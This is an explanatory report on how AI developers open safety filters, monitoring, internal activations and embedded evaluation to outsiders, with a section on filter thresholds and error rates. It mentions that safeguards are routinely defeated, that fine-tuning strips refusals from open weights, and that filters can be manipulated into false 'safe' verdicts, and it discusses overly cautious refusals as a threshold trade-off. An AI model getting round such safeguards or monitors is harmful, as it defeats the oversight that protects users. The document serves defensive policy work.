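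Two other researchers defended the release. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term pain but stronger defences in the long run, and thought OpenAI probably considered its own products safe enough because they have other protections. Robert Trager of Oxford argued that determined attackers succeed anyway. Without looking for one, his group had recently found a method that defeated all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. He said a free filter is still useful against less determined people.

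Trager's reply is a good argument for releasing the filter, but it does not answer the charge that the filter creates false security. If determined attackers get through anyway, a company that expects the filter to stop them is mistaken whether or not the weights are public. The remedy is to tell deployers how well the filter holds up under attack. The technical report's tests of resistance to manipulation measured whether gpt-oss-safeguard would itself answer forbidden requests in a chat, a use OpenAI advises against. They did not measure how often a hostile message could get a false "safe" verdict.

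The nearest evidence comes from tests in which a user's message conflicted with the operator's instructions. These tests matter for a filter because an attacker may have written the text it judges. In one test, OpenAI's smaller safety model followed the operator's instructions 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary gpt-oss model of the same size. The larger safety model followed them 73% of the time, compared with 78% for its ordinary counterpart. OpenAI does not know why its safety models did worse than the originals on most tests of this kind.

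John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, raised a different objection, warning that the whole industry might adopt one company's idea of safety. Letting each deployer write its own policy largely addresses this concern, but may not fully resolve it. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for agreeing with human experts, and a model trained the same way could follow those experts' habits in cases that a deployer's policy leaves open.

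### Newer open filters

A year later, gpt-oss-safeguard still does well on general harm, but faster open models now match it there and beat it on custom rules. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the 20-billion-parameter version with a filter of the same name that they had built at the bank Capital One, and with Gemma 4, a general-purpose open-weight model from Google. Across five public tests and one of their own, gpt-oss-safeguard had an average F1 of 90.5 at low reasoning effort, and the other two both had 90.3. On the test that supplied new rules with each request, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 86.7, AdaGuard 88.2 and Gemma 4 88.8. Gemma 4 took about 4 seconds per item, compared with 8 for gpt-oss-safeguard. At the highest reasoning effort, gpt-oss-safeguard took 63 seconds and its average F1 fell to 82.0.

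The Capital One group wrote the custom-rules test, so its own filter's lead on that test is weak evidence. Gemma 4's lead is more persuasive because the group had less to gain from it.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* ran 14 open filters on 79,331 samples. A 4-billion-parameter filter from Alibaba's Qwen family caught the largest share of harmful items, 84%, ahead of the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard. A high catch rate can, however, result from flagging too much. Qwen's filter also has fixed categories. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard* (a different filter with the same name), tested a Qwen filter of that size on DynaBench, a set of conversations with custom rules, and it caught fewer than 2% of the violations. DynaGuard, which reads the rules, caught 69%. A deployer that only needs to block widely recognised harms can therefore use a small, fast filter,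 while one with unusual rules needs a filter that reads them.

Deployers that handle images need a different kind of filter. *SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes an open filter that applies written rules to both text and images. Under changed rules, the filter judged 74% of items correctly, compared with 65% for a general model of similar size. Ant Group did not list gpt-oss-safeguard among the filters it compared, so the two have no scores from the same test. NVIDIA offers a smaller text filter for custom policies, and its *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a switch that turns off the reasoning when speed matters more. Most of these figures come from companies promoting their own filters, a problem that *BELLS-O*, a comparison of 28 systems from 17 providers, describes as common in the field.

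### Why people can remove a filter from an open-weight model

A developer that publishes a model's weights may also publish a filter, but people who download the model don't have to use it. The filter is a separate program, and the model works the same without it. Stable Diffusion's filter, for example, checked each image after the model had made it, so users who ran the software themselves could skip that step. Users of a hosted model can't skip the filter, because it runs on machines they don't control.

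Safeguards inside the weights are harder to remove but not secure. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further (fine-tune it) until it stops refusing harmful requests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of controlling a model in use and concluded that fine-tuning removes the controls inside the model, although controls outside it can survive. For instance, a cloud company that rents out computers for the altered model could still filter its answers, but a person who runs the model at home would avoid that filter.

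A filter that comes with an open-weight model therefore helps deployers who want one, but it does nothing to stop people who download the model to misuse it.

### Connection points before and after generation

A developer has more control over a hosted model and can share some of that control by letting outsiders supply the input filter, the output filter or both. An outside filter receives the full text and can block it, but has no access to the user's identity or past requests.

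Checking the request often delays the user less than checking the answer. Artificial Analysis points out that a filter can often examine the request while the model works on the answer, so the user hardly notices. Blocking a request early also saves the cost of answering it. To check an answer, the product may have to hold back text that it would otherwise show word by word. A small filter can keep the wait short. In the Capital One tests, Meta's Llama Guard 3 took 0.8 seconds, about a tenth of gpt-oss-safeguard's best time.

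Agents, which are models that act through other software, need another check before or after each action. Feng and colleagues give the example of sending a document, which one company's rules may allow and another's forbid. A filter can tell whether an action is allowed only if it receives both the company's rules and a record of what the agent has done.

The effect on privacy depends on where the outside filter runs. If it runs on its maker's servers, another company receives every conversation. If the maker supplies software that runs on the deployer's or developer's machines, the conversations need not leave those machines. Connecting a tool also gives attackers a new way to steal data. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe a theft that Google reported in August 2025. Customers of the company Salesloft had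 deliberately connected its chatbot, Drift, which they trusted, to their Salesforce systems. Attackers stole the digital keys for those connections and used them to take large amounts of customer data.

Somebody also has to decide what happens when the outside filter fails. Mozilla.ai's software for gpt-oss-safeguard treats content as unsafe if it cannot find a verdict in the model's reply. This is cautious, but a broken filter can then stop the whole product from working.

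### Logs and account signals

A developer can also open its account monitoring to outsiders. With access to logs, an outside tool could spot a harmful project that someone has split across dozens of harmless-looking questions or several accounts, and recommend a warning or a ban. Because the tool works after the model has responded, it adds no delay, but it can only prevent later requests.

Logs are also the most private data a developer can share, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and families. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users in a way that monitoring a model's training does not, and that the law on monitoring requests lags behind the technology. A leak would harm users, who had no say in whether their logs were shared. A developer can reduce the risk by sharing account signals instead of conversations, such as how often an account has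 triggered a filter, under scrambled identifiers. An outside tool can use these signals to find repeat offenders, but it can't check whether the filter was right to flag them.

In Ansari's wider assessment of monitoring and similar controls, commercial technology already existed for 15 of the 20 mechanisms, but he judged them ready only where the deployer cooperates and the users have low or medium skill. None was adequate against a deployer with a state's resources.

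### The model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. These carry information about the text that may never appear in the model's answer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise the activations that accompany harmful requests, and a developer could let an outsider's probe run inside its systems. The probe adds little delay because the model computes the activations anyway, and it can flag a harmful request before the model writes anything. But the outsider would have to rebuild the probe for every new model, because the numbers mean something different in each.

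Access to the model's internals puts the developer's own secrets most at risk. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that even the probabilities a model assigns to its next word can help an outsider work out its size and design. They also warn that people who can examine a developer's safety filters learn about weaknesses that would help attackers if the knowledge leaked. They think developers can probably manage these risks with ordinary precautions, such as confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and interfaces that let outsiders run certain analyses without receiving the weights. A probe only needs to read from the model. Letting an outside tool change the model is a much bigger step, because a bad change would affect every user.

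### The access levels proposed in 2026

Developers and outsiders have lacked common terms for how deep such access goes. Developers who follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the AI Act, should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the word. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access in January 2026, and in May Hurel and colleagues adopted them in a report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. Both groups wrote for evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, so the last column of this table extrapolates from their work to safety tools.

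| Level | What the evaluator gets | Matching standard in the EU Code, according to Charnock and colleagues | When they think it might suit | Outside safety tool that would need it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black box" | Questions and answers, basic documents | "Best practice" | Minor updates, models that pose little systemic risk | A filter on requests and answers |
| AL2, "grey box" | A partial view of the internals, more detailed documents | "The state of the art" | Large jumps in ability | A probe that reads selected activations |
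| AL3, "white box" | Weights, activations, training data, full documents | "More innovative" | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result | Few, if any |

The two papers use the levels for different purposes. Charnock and colleagues want evaluations to be more thorough, so they also consider how much time evaluators get. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hurel and colleagues focus more on security. With advice from 39 experts and support from Google, they matched types of access to seven kinds of security risk, from stolen models to accounts that stay open after an evaluator has finished. They warn that access that looks harmless can lead to more serious risks, since answers to ordinary questions are enough to train an imitation of the model.

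The two accounts also differ on which level includes the model's chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators with black-box access sometimes see it, whereas Hurel and colleagues put the raw chain of thought at AL2. An outside filter that reads a model's reasoning as well as its answer would therefore need AL1 under the first account and AL2 under the second.

Neither scheme fits safety tools well. An evaluator usually works with a model for days or weeks and reports what it finds, whereas a safety tool runs on live traffic for years and needs the power to block things, which is separate from how much it can see. The RUSI table of access types covers outputs, internals, settings, training data, connected software and hardware, but not users' conversations or accounts, which are the most sensitive items for an outside tool that reads logs. A developer could still use the levels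 to describe how much of the model a tool may see, but would need separate rules for user data and for the power to block.

### Antivirus software and the Windows kernel

The closest precedent for deep access by outside safety tools is antivirus software on Windows. For years, antivirus makers altered the Windows kernel in ways Microsoft never documented or approved. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and hardware. Software that runs there can observe and block almost anything on the computer, but a serious mistake can stop it entirely.

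Microsoft ended this in the 64-bit versions of Windows with a feature called PatchGuard, which shuts the computer down if it detects changes to protected parts of the kernel. Few people used those versions at first, but Symantec and McAfee protested publicly in 2006, when Windows Vista was about to appear. They argued that criminals would find ways around PatchGuard while honest security companies would obey it. They also suspected a commercial motive, because Microsoft had just begun to sell antivirus software. Microsoft replied that unapproved changes made Windows unstable and less secure. Under pressure from the European Commission, it agreed in October 2006 to build official interfaces for security products, and it delivered them with Vista's first service pack in 2008. In 2009 it promised the Commission that rival security products could use the same interfaces as its own.

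Antivirus makers kept running approved code in the kernel, which remained risky. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, a data file that its kernel software used to detect new threats. The software expected 20 values, but the update called for a 21st, and trying to read it crashed the computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't help computers that could no longer start, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

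Microsoft said its promise to the Commission prevented it from shutting outsiders out of the kernel. The Commission answered that Microsoft was free to choose its own design and had never raised the security concern. Both statements can be true, because the promise was about equal treatment. Microsoft could have moved all security software out of the kernel, including its own. It moved in that direction in June 2025, when it announced a preview of a Windows platform on which security products run outside the kernel, like ordinary programs, and began to require partners to release updates gradually. Some security companies were wary, including the Slovak antivirus company ESET, which had insisted in 2024 that kernel access must remain an option.

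AI developers can learn from the compromise in this history. Outside tools can get much of what they need through documented interfaces, without running inside the most delicate part of the system, and gradual updates limit the damage from a mistake. CrowdStrike's faulty file was data, not program code, so a new policy for a safety filter deserves the same caution as new software. The Vista dispute is also a reason to be suspicious when a developer refuses access on security grounds while selling a competing safety product, although Microsoft's concern about stability was justified.

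The outage does not show that deep access makes systems less secure. It was an accident, and nobody has weighed the damage it caused against the attacks that kernel-level software has stopped. The comparison is also imperfect because CrowdStrike's software ran on millions of computers that belonged to other people, while a hosted model runs in one company's data centres. A faulty filter there could affect every user at once, but the developer could switch it off centrally, without anyone visiting the machines. Windows could also offer stable interfaces because events such as opening a file mean the same thing from one version to the next. Activations don't keep their meaning between versions of a model, so a developer can more easily promise a lasting connection point for text than for the model's internals.

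## Choosing whom to admit

A developer can let anyone use what it opens, accept applications or invite particular people. OpenAI's Moderation API and the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard are open to almost everyone. Developers usually take applications for "trusted access", in which they loosen some of a model's safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. Invitations are more common when the access is deep or the model is new. For example, Anthropic began Project Glasswing by offering its Claude Mythos model to selected organisations so they could look for flaws in important software.

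| | Open to all | On application | By invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | None for downloaded weights, an account for a hosted service | Government ID or company registration, often with proof of relevant work | The developer picks the organisation and may vet each person |
| Permitted uses | Whatever the licence or usage policy allows | Listed kinds of work, usually for the applicant's own organisation | An agreed project |
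| Data handling | The developer sees nothing of downloaded copies | The developer usually keeps records to look for misuse | Outsiders often work on the developer's premises and equipment |
| Publication | Outsiders decide | Outsiders can report flaws through coordinated disclosure | The developer may ask for redactions or a delay |
| Removal | Impossible for downloaded weights | The developer can suspend access at its own discretion | The contract sets an end date |

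Developers tend to invite people they already know, whereas an application process with published criteria gives strangers a chance to qualify. But invitations are quicker to arrange, and the terms can be tailored to a single project.

### Why tool makers may need more than an ordinary account

Somebody who builds a safety filter needs examples of what it should catch. For an output filter, that means harmful answers in the style of the model it will protect, plus harmless answers that look similar. These are hard to collect through an ordinary account because the model refuses many of the requests and the developer's own filters block some of the answers. Repeated attempts also look like misuse, for which OpenAI can cut off an API customer. Testers also can't tell whether their own filter would have caught an answer if the developer's filter stops the request first.

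Tool makers can instead collect examples from an open-weight model that no longer refuses harmful requests, but a filter trained on one model's answers may do worse on another's.

Developers have done most to solve this problem in cybersecurity, where defenders routinely need to study attacks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* mentions two kinds of legitimate work that Claude may block: checking that an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) works, and attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The programme loosens only cybersecurity safeguards. Safeguards for other fields, such as biology, stay on for every member, so the programme is little use to someone building a filter for questions about biological weapons.

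### Microsoft's Active Protections Program

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), an older programme in computer security, faces the same dilemma. It tells selected security firms about flaws in Microsoft's products before the company releases a patch. Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code*, which quotes The Register, reports that members sign a non-disclosure agreement and typically get the details two weeks before Microsoft's monthly patch day. Antivirus makers can use the time to prepare protection for their customers, but if a single member is careless or dishonest, attackers could use the same details to write an exploit and harm the people the programme protects.

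TecnetOne, a security vendor, lists three cases in which Microsoft or others suspected a leak. In 2012 Microsoft blamed a Chinese company for leaking information about a critical Windows flaw. In 2021 some suspected that attackers targeting Exchange, Microsoft's email server, had obtained details through MAPP. Microsoft suspected another leak in 2025, after attacks on its document-sharing software SharePoint. According to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, the victims of those attacks included dozens of government agencies and companies.

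The suspicion in 2025 rested largely on timing. *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*, published by MSPoweruser, reports that attackers began probing SharePoint servers on 7 July, hours after some MAPP members received the details. Microsoft attributed the attacks to groups linked to China. The timing suggests a leak but doesn't prove one, because a researcher had demonstrated the main flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin in May. Others therefore already knew it existed and could have looked for it themselves.

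Microsoft changed the rules that month without expelling its Chinese members. Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) quotes its spokesman David Cuddy as saying it would limit access in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", which include China. Members there no longer get proof-of-concept code, a working example of an attack. According to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025), they receive only a general written description.

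The new rule applies without proof that any particular firm leaked. The rule is reasonable because a company can't credibly promise secrecy if its government can require it to report what it learns. But it leaves honest firms in those countries with less information they can use to protect their customers.

Every additional member makes a leak more likely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each member has an independent 1% chance of leaking in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, with 50 members and about 63% with 100. A developer can limit the damage by giving most members only what they need and reserving the most dangerous material for a few. The AI programmes of 2026 do this with tiers.

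### Trusted access for cybersecurity

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme, now called Daybreak, has a Blue and a Red tier. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access until October 2026, when Anthropic divided it into three.

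| Anthropic's tier | Main permitted work | Who may apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

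Anthropic asks individuals for government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for details such as a registration number. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must also prove its expertise, for example with an industry accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly recorded flaw. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

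OpenAI also checks the government ID of individual applicants. It requires them to have a paid plan and a physical security key. The key makes a stolen password less useful, which matters because a developer can't tell from an initial identity check who is using the account a month later. OpenAI does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

Both companies restrict what members can do with the access. Anthropic's basic approval covers work on the member's own systems and independent research into flaws. A firm that wants to serve customers needs separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but does not yet approve products that let customers do either. OpenAI's contract limits access to the member's own staff, who may not share or sell it without written consent. A tool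 maker could therefore use either programme for its own research, but would need further permission to build the loosened model into a product it sells.

Anthropic normally keeps members' data to look for misuse. This is awkward for security firms, whose work can reveal their clients' weaknesses. Organisations already exempt from data retention keep that exemption when they use the programme for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control.

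Developers largely decide whom to remove. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary for safety or its business. Its contract also makes most customers pay the costs if somebody sues OpenAI because the customer broke the programme's terms, and removes the usual limits on the customer's liability. A bank can probably accept that risk more easily than a small charity.

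### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October and November 2026 both companies began to give outsiders much deeper access for a different purpose, evaluation. These evaluators sometimes test the developer's safeguards as well as its models. One of them, Apollo Research, had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks can arise while a company is using the model internally. Those risks depend partly on how well the company monitors the model.

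Anthropic announced the first arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, saying it had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator. The team has six members, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

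Two METR reports, published 16 days apart, show the difference between the old terms and the new. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the old terms. They saw only an internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block their review completely. Anthropic removed nothing, although METR made minor changes in response to its comments. METR's later report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on much deeper access under the new terms. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

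METR had stronger publication rights but published less evidence, probably because its staff had seen more confidential information. It was able to say that Anthropic had made redactions and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much of the argument is missing, though they have to take METR's word for it.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce likewise says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

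OpenAI had to approve Transluce's staff, who were due to start six weeks of work in early December. They can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw chains of thought. They cannot publish results about internal-only models. For released models, OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for non-public information to be redacted. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes to the same committee.

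Apollo Research has a longer pilot, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the pilot's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

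OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is reasonable for a safeguard failure that attackers could use, and it resembles the embargo in coordinated disclosure. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because outsiders have no other way to examine those models' risks.

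### Objections to gatekeeping

Selective admission tends to favour large organisations. To get Red Team Access, an applicant must attest that it uses company-controlled devices, controls on outgoing network traffic and background checks, all of which a large bank is likely to have already. Individuals cannot apply for that tier. Anthropic lets a smaller testing firm without an accreditation qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and can show a recent redacted report or a client reference. Independent researchers and people who maintain open-source software can apply for Defense Access. These routes meet much of the objection that selection favours large organisations, but they leave out the lone researchers, common in computer security, who are good at writing exploits.

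Honest defenders also face refusals and delays, while attackers don't have to wait for approval. Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Daybreak is not available in every region, and OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some individuals from the Blue tier because of its own technical error, then asked them to reapply without guaranteeing readmission. Even approved users run into blocks at both companies.

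While Anthropic considers applicants for a higher tier, it gives them a lower one if they qualify, so delays do less harm. Ordinary accounts are also good enough for much defensive work, such as reviewing code and fixing known flaws. A developer has some reason to keep its checks secret, because explaining a refusal in detail could help an impostor. But it could have a person review the decision without revealing how the checks work, and people who lost access through the developer's mistake should not have to start again.

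The case for strict checks is that attackers may target the outsiders. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole one of its API keys, which worked only for public models, and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An organisation that holds several developers' secrets will be an attractive target, even if its staff are honest.

A different complaint is that companies choose their own examiners. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. He also cites METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from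 an audit.

METR's defenders can cite its funding and record. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions when Anthropic checked their October review, even though Anthropic could have vetoed it. This single review is some evidence that an examiner chosen by a company can keep its own conclusions. It does not address Gyges's point about authority, since Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

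Other examiners have closer financial ties. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but says pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

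Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose remedies from older kinds of auditing. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and a separate body would accredit auditors and could remove them. Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work from these proposals but would also be bound by the stricter rules. Little of this exists yet. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

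### What an admission decision should put in writing

Until such standards exist, each developer writes its own terms, and outsiders can compare them only if they are public. The programmes of 2026 suggest that a written decision should answer these questions:

- What proof of identity and skill will the developer accept, including from people with no employer or accreditation?
- Which safeguards will it loosen, and may a tool maker use the resulting material to train a filter and sell it?
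- What records will the developer keep of the outsider's work, who can read them, and for how long?
- When will the applicant get an answer, and who will hear an appeal?
- On what grounds can the developer redact or delay a publication, and can the outsider say that it did so?
- Who pays for the work, and what other ties do the two sides have?
- What security must the outsider maintain, and whom must it tell about a leak?
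- What would end the access early, and could the outsider still publish what it had found by then?

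## Testing a safety filter and setting its threshold

An organisation that has obtained a filter has to measure how often the filter is wrong and choose a threshold, the score at which the product acts. These tasks should be done together because the filter's error rates depend on the threshold.

### From a score to a decision

A filter converts an item into numbers that represent its features, such as patterns of words or shapes. Training on labelled examples determines how much each feature counts. The filter combines the features into a score, usually between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that the item looks more like the harmful examples. Commercial services often return several scores at once, for categories such as hate speech and threats, and leave the deployer to set the thresholds. (A model like gpt-oss-safeguard, which answers only yes or no, has no threshold to set.)

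If a filter is calibrated, about 80% of the items it gives a score of 0.8 are harmful. Otherwise, a score of 0.8 can't be read as an 80% chance that the item is harmful.

Three figures describe how well a filter works at a given threshold. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Lowering the threshold can raise recall and never reduces it, because the filter still flags everything it flagged before, but it adds false alarms and usually reduces precision. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, note that this trade-off often leads either to missed harm or to overly cautious refusals.

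### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are abusive. Its filter has 90% recall, so it flags 90 of the abusive images. Its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 innocent ones. Of the roughly 1,090 flagged images, 90 are abusive, so precision is about 8%.

Precision is so low because of the base rate, which is the share of all items that are harmful before any filtering. Innocent images outnumber abusive ones by about 10,000 to 1 in this example, so a tiny error rate on the innocent images is enough to swamp the correct flags. With recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate b,

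precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

The same filter would have a precision of about 90% on a service where 1% of images were abusive, but 0.9% where only 10 in a million were. On a test set that was half abusive, its precision would be 99.9%, so a deployer that relied on this figure from a brochure would badly overestimate the filter's precision on its own traffic.

Moving the threshold changes the filter's mix of errors. The figures below are invented, but they show a typical pattern for one filter run on the same million images at different thresholds.

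| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Abusive images flagged | Innocent images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.02% | 70 | about 200 | 26% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| Low | 97% | 0.5% | 97 | about 5,000 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 20 more abusive images but also flags 800 more innocent ones, or 40 innocent images for each abusive one. Lowering it again, from middle to low, finds only 7 more abusive images and flags 4,000 more innocent ones, or about 570 for each. The point at which finding more abusive images is no longer worth the extra work depends on what happens to a flagged image.

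No threshold gives this filter both 90% recall and 50% precision. That would require a false-alarm rate of 0.009%, about eleven times lower than before, which only a better filter could achieve.

### What happens to a flagged item

If the service in the example automatically banned everyone who uploaded a flagged image, it would ban about 11 innocent people for every offender. If reviewers checked the flags first, correctly confirming 95% of the abusive images and wrongly confirming 1% of the innocent ones, they would confirm about 86 abusive images and 10 innocent ones. Precision would rise from 8% to about 90%, while recall would fall only from 90% to about 86%.

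Reviewing 1,090 images at 30 seconds each takes about nine hours. A service with ten million images a day would need about 90 hours of review a day, or 11 people working full shifts. The work is also distressing, even though most of the images are innocent. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) cites research on outsourced moderators who face severe mental health problems and earn as little as $1.80 an hour.

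Reviewers also need to agree on how to classify images. Google's free child-safety tools rank unknown images so that reviewers see the most likely abuse first, but reviewers must still decide how to classify each one. WeProtect's *A vital new resource in the fight against child sexual abuse material* presents new guidelines meant to make those decisions consistent.

Hartmann and colleagues describe three common ways to use a filter's scores. A moderator can decide every case with the score as a guide, or can review only the items that score close to the threshold. A deployer with little money may automatically delete everything above the threshold. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind a widely used moderation service called Perspective API, discourages full automation because its models make mistakes.

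The threshold should depend on the action the filter triggers. If a deployer thinks that missing a harmful item is 50 times as bad as reviewing a harmless one, it should review anything with more than about a 2% chance of being harmful, because the expected harm from the two errors is equal at a probability of 1/51. An automatic ban should require a much higher probability, since a wrongful ban does far more harm than a needless review. Milder penalties can have a lower threshold than a ban. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), for example, ChatGPT now responds to attempts to find child abuse material with a warning and a 24-hour pause, and repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. Setting thresholds by probability requires calibrated scores, so a deployer should check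 calibration on its own traffic.

### An independent audit of five moderation services

Hartmann and colleagues tested how well commercial filters recognise hate speech. Between March and August 2024 they sent more than five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Jigsaw. They had no access to the filters' weights or training data, and three of the five providers did not disclose even the date of their model. Jigsaw's Perspective API was limited to one query per second, so one experiment on it took two weeks of continuous requests.

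The sentences came from four public datasets. Civil Comments has long human-written comments and HateXplain has shorter ones, and both contain mostly explicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) concentrates on stereotypes and implied insults, and ToxiGen contains implicit hate partly generated by a language model. Each cell in this table gives the share of hateful items the service missed, then the share of harmless items it wrongly flagged.

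| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% / 7.5% | 20% / 44.2% | 25.1% / 12.9% |
| Google Natural Language API | 1.8% / 58.4% | 4% / 76.8% | 22.4% / 50.3% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28.1% / 20.4% | 10.3% / 61.2% | 42% / 32% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 25.6% / 17.1% | 8.9% / 41.1% | 53.4% / 9% |
| Perspective API | 20.9% / 3.3% | 20.6% / 42.3% | 55% / 21.8% |

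Google's service missed the fewest hateful items in all three columns, but only because it flagged so much. Hartmann and colleagues judged Amazon's and OpenAI's services the most consistent overall, although OpenAI's still missed more than half of the implicit hate in SBIC.

All these datasets contain roughly equal amounts of hateful and harmless text, which makes the services easy to compare but doesn't show how they would perform where hateful text is rare. On Civil Comments, Amazon's service had the highest accuracy, at 92%, compared with 88% for Perspective. But if only 1% of a forum's comments were hateful, the same error rates would result in a precision of about 11% for Amazon and 20% for Perspective, because Perspective raised fewer than half as many false alarms. A forum with few moderators might therefore reasonably prefer Perspective.

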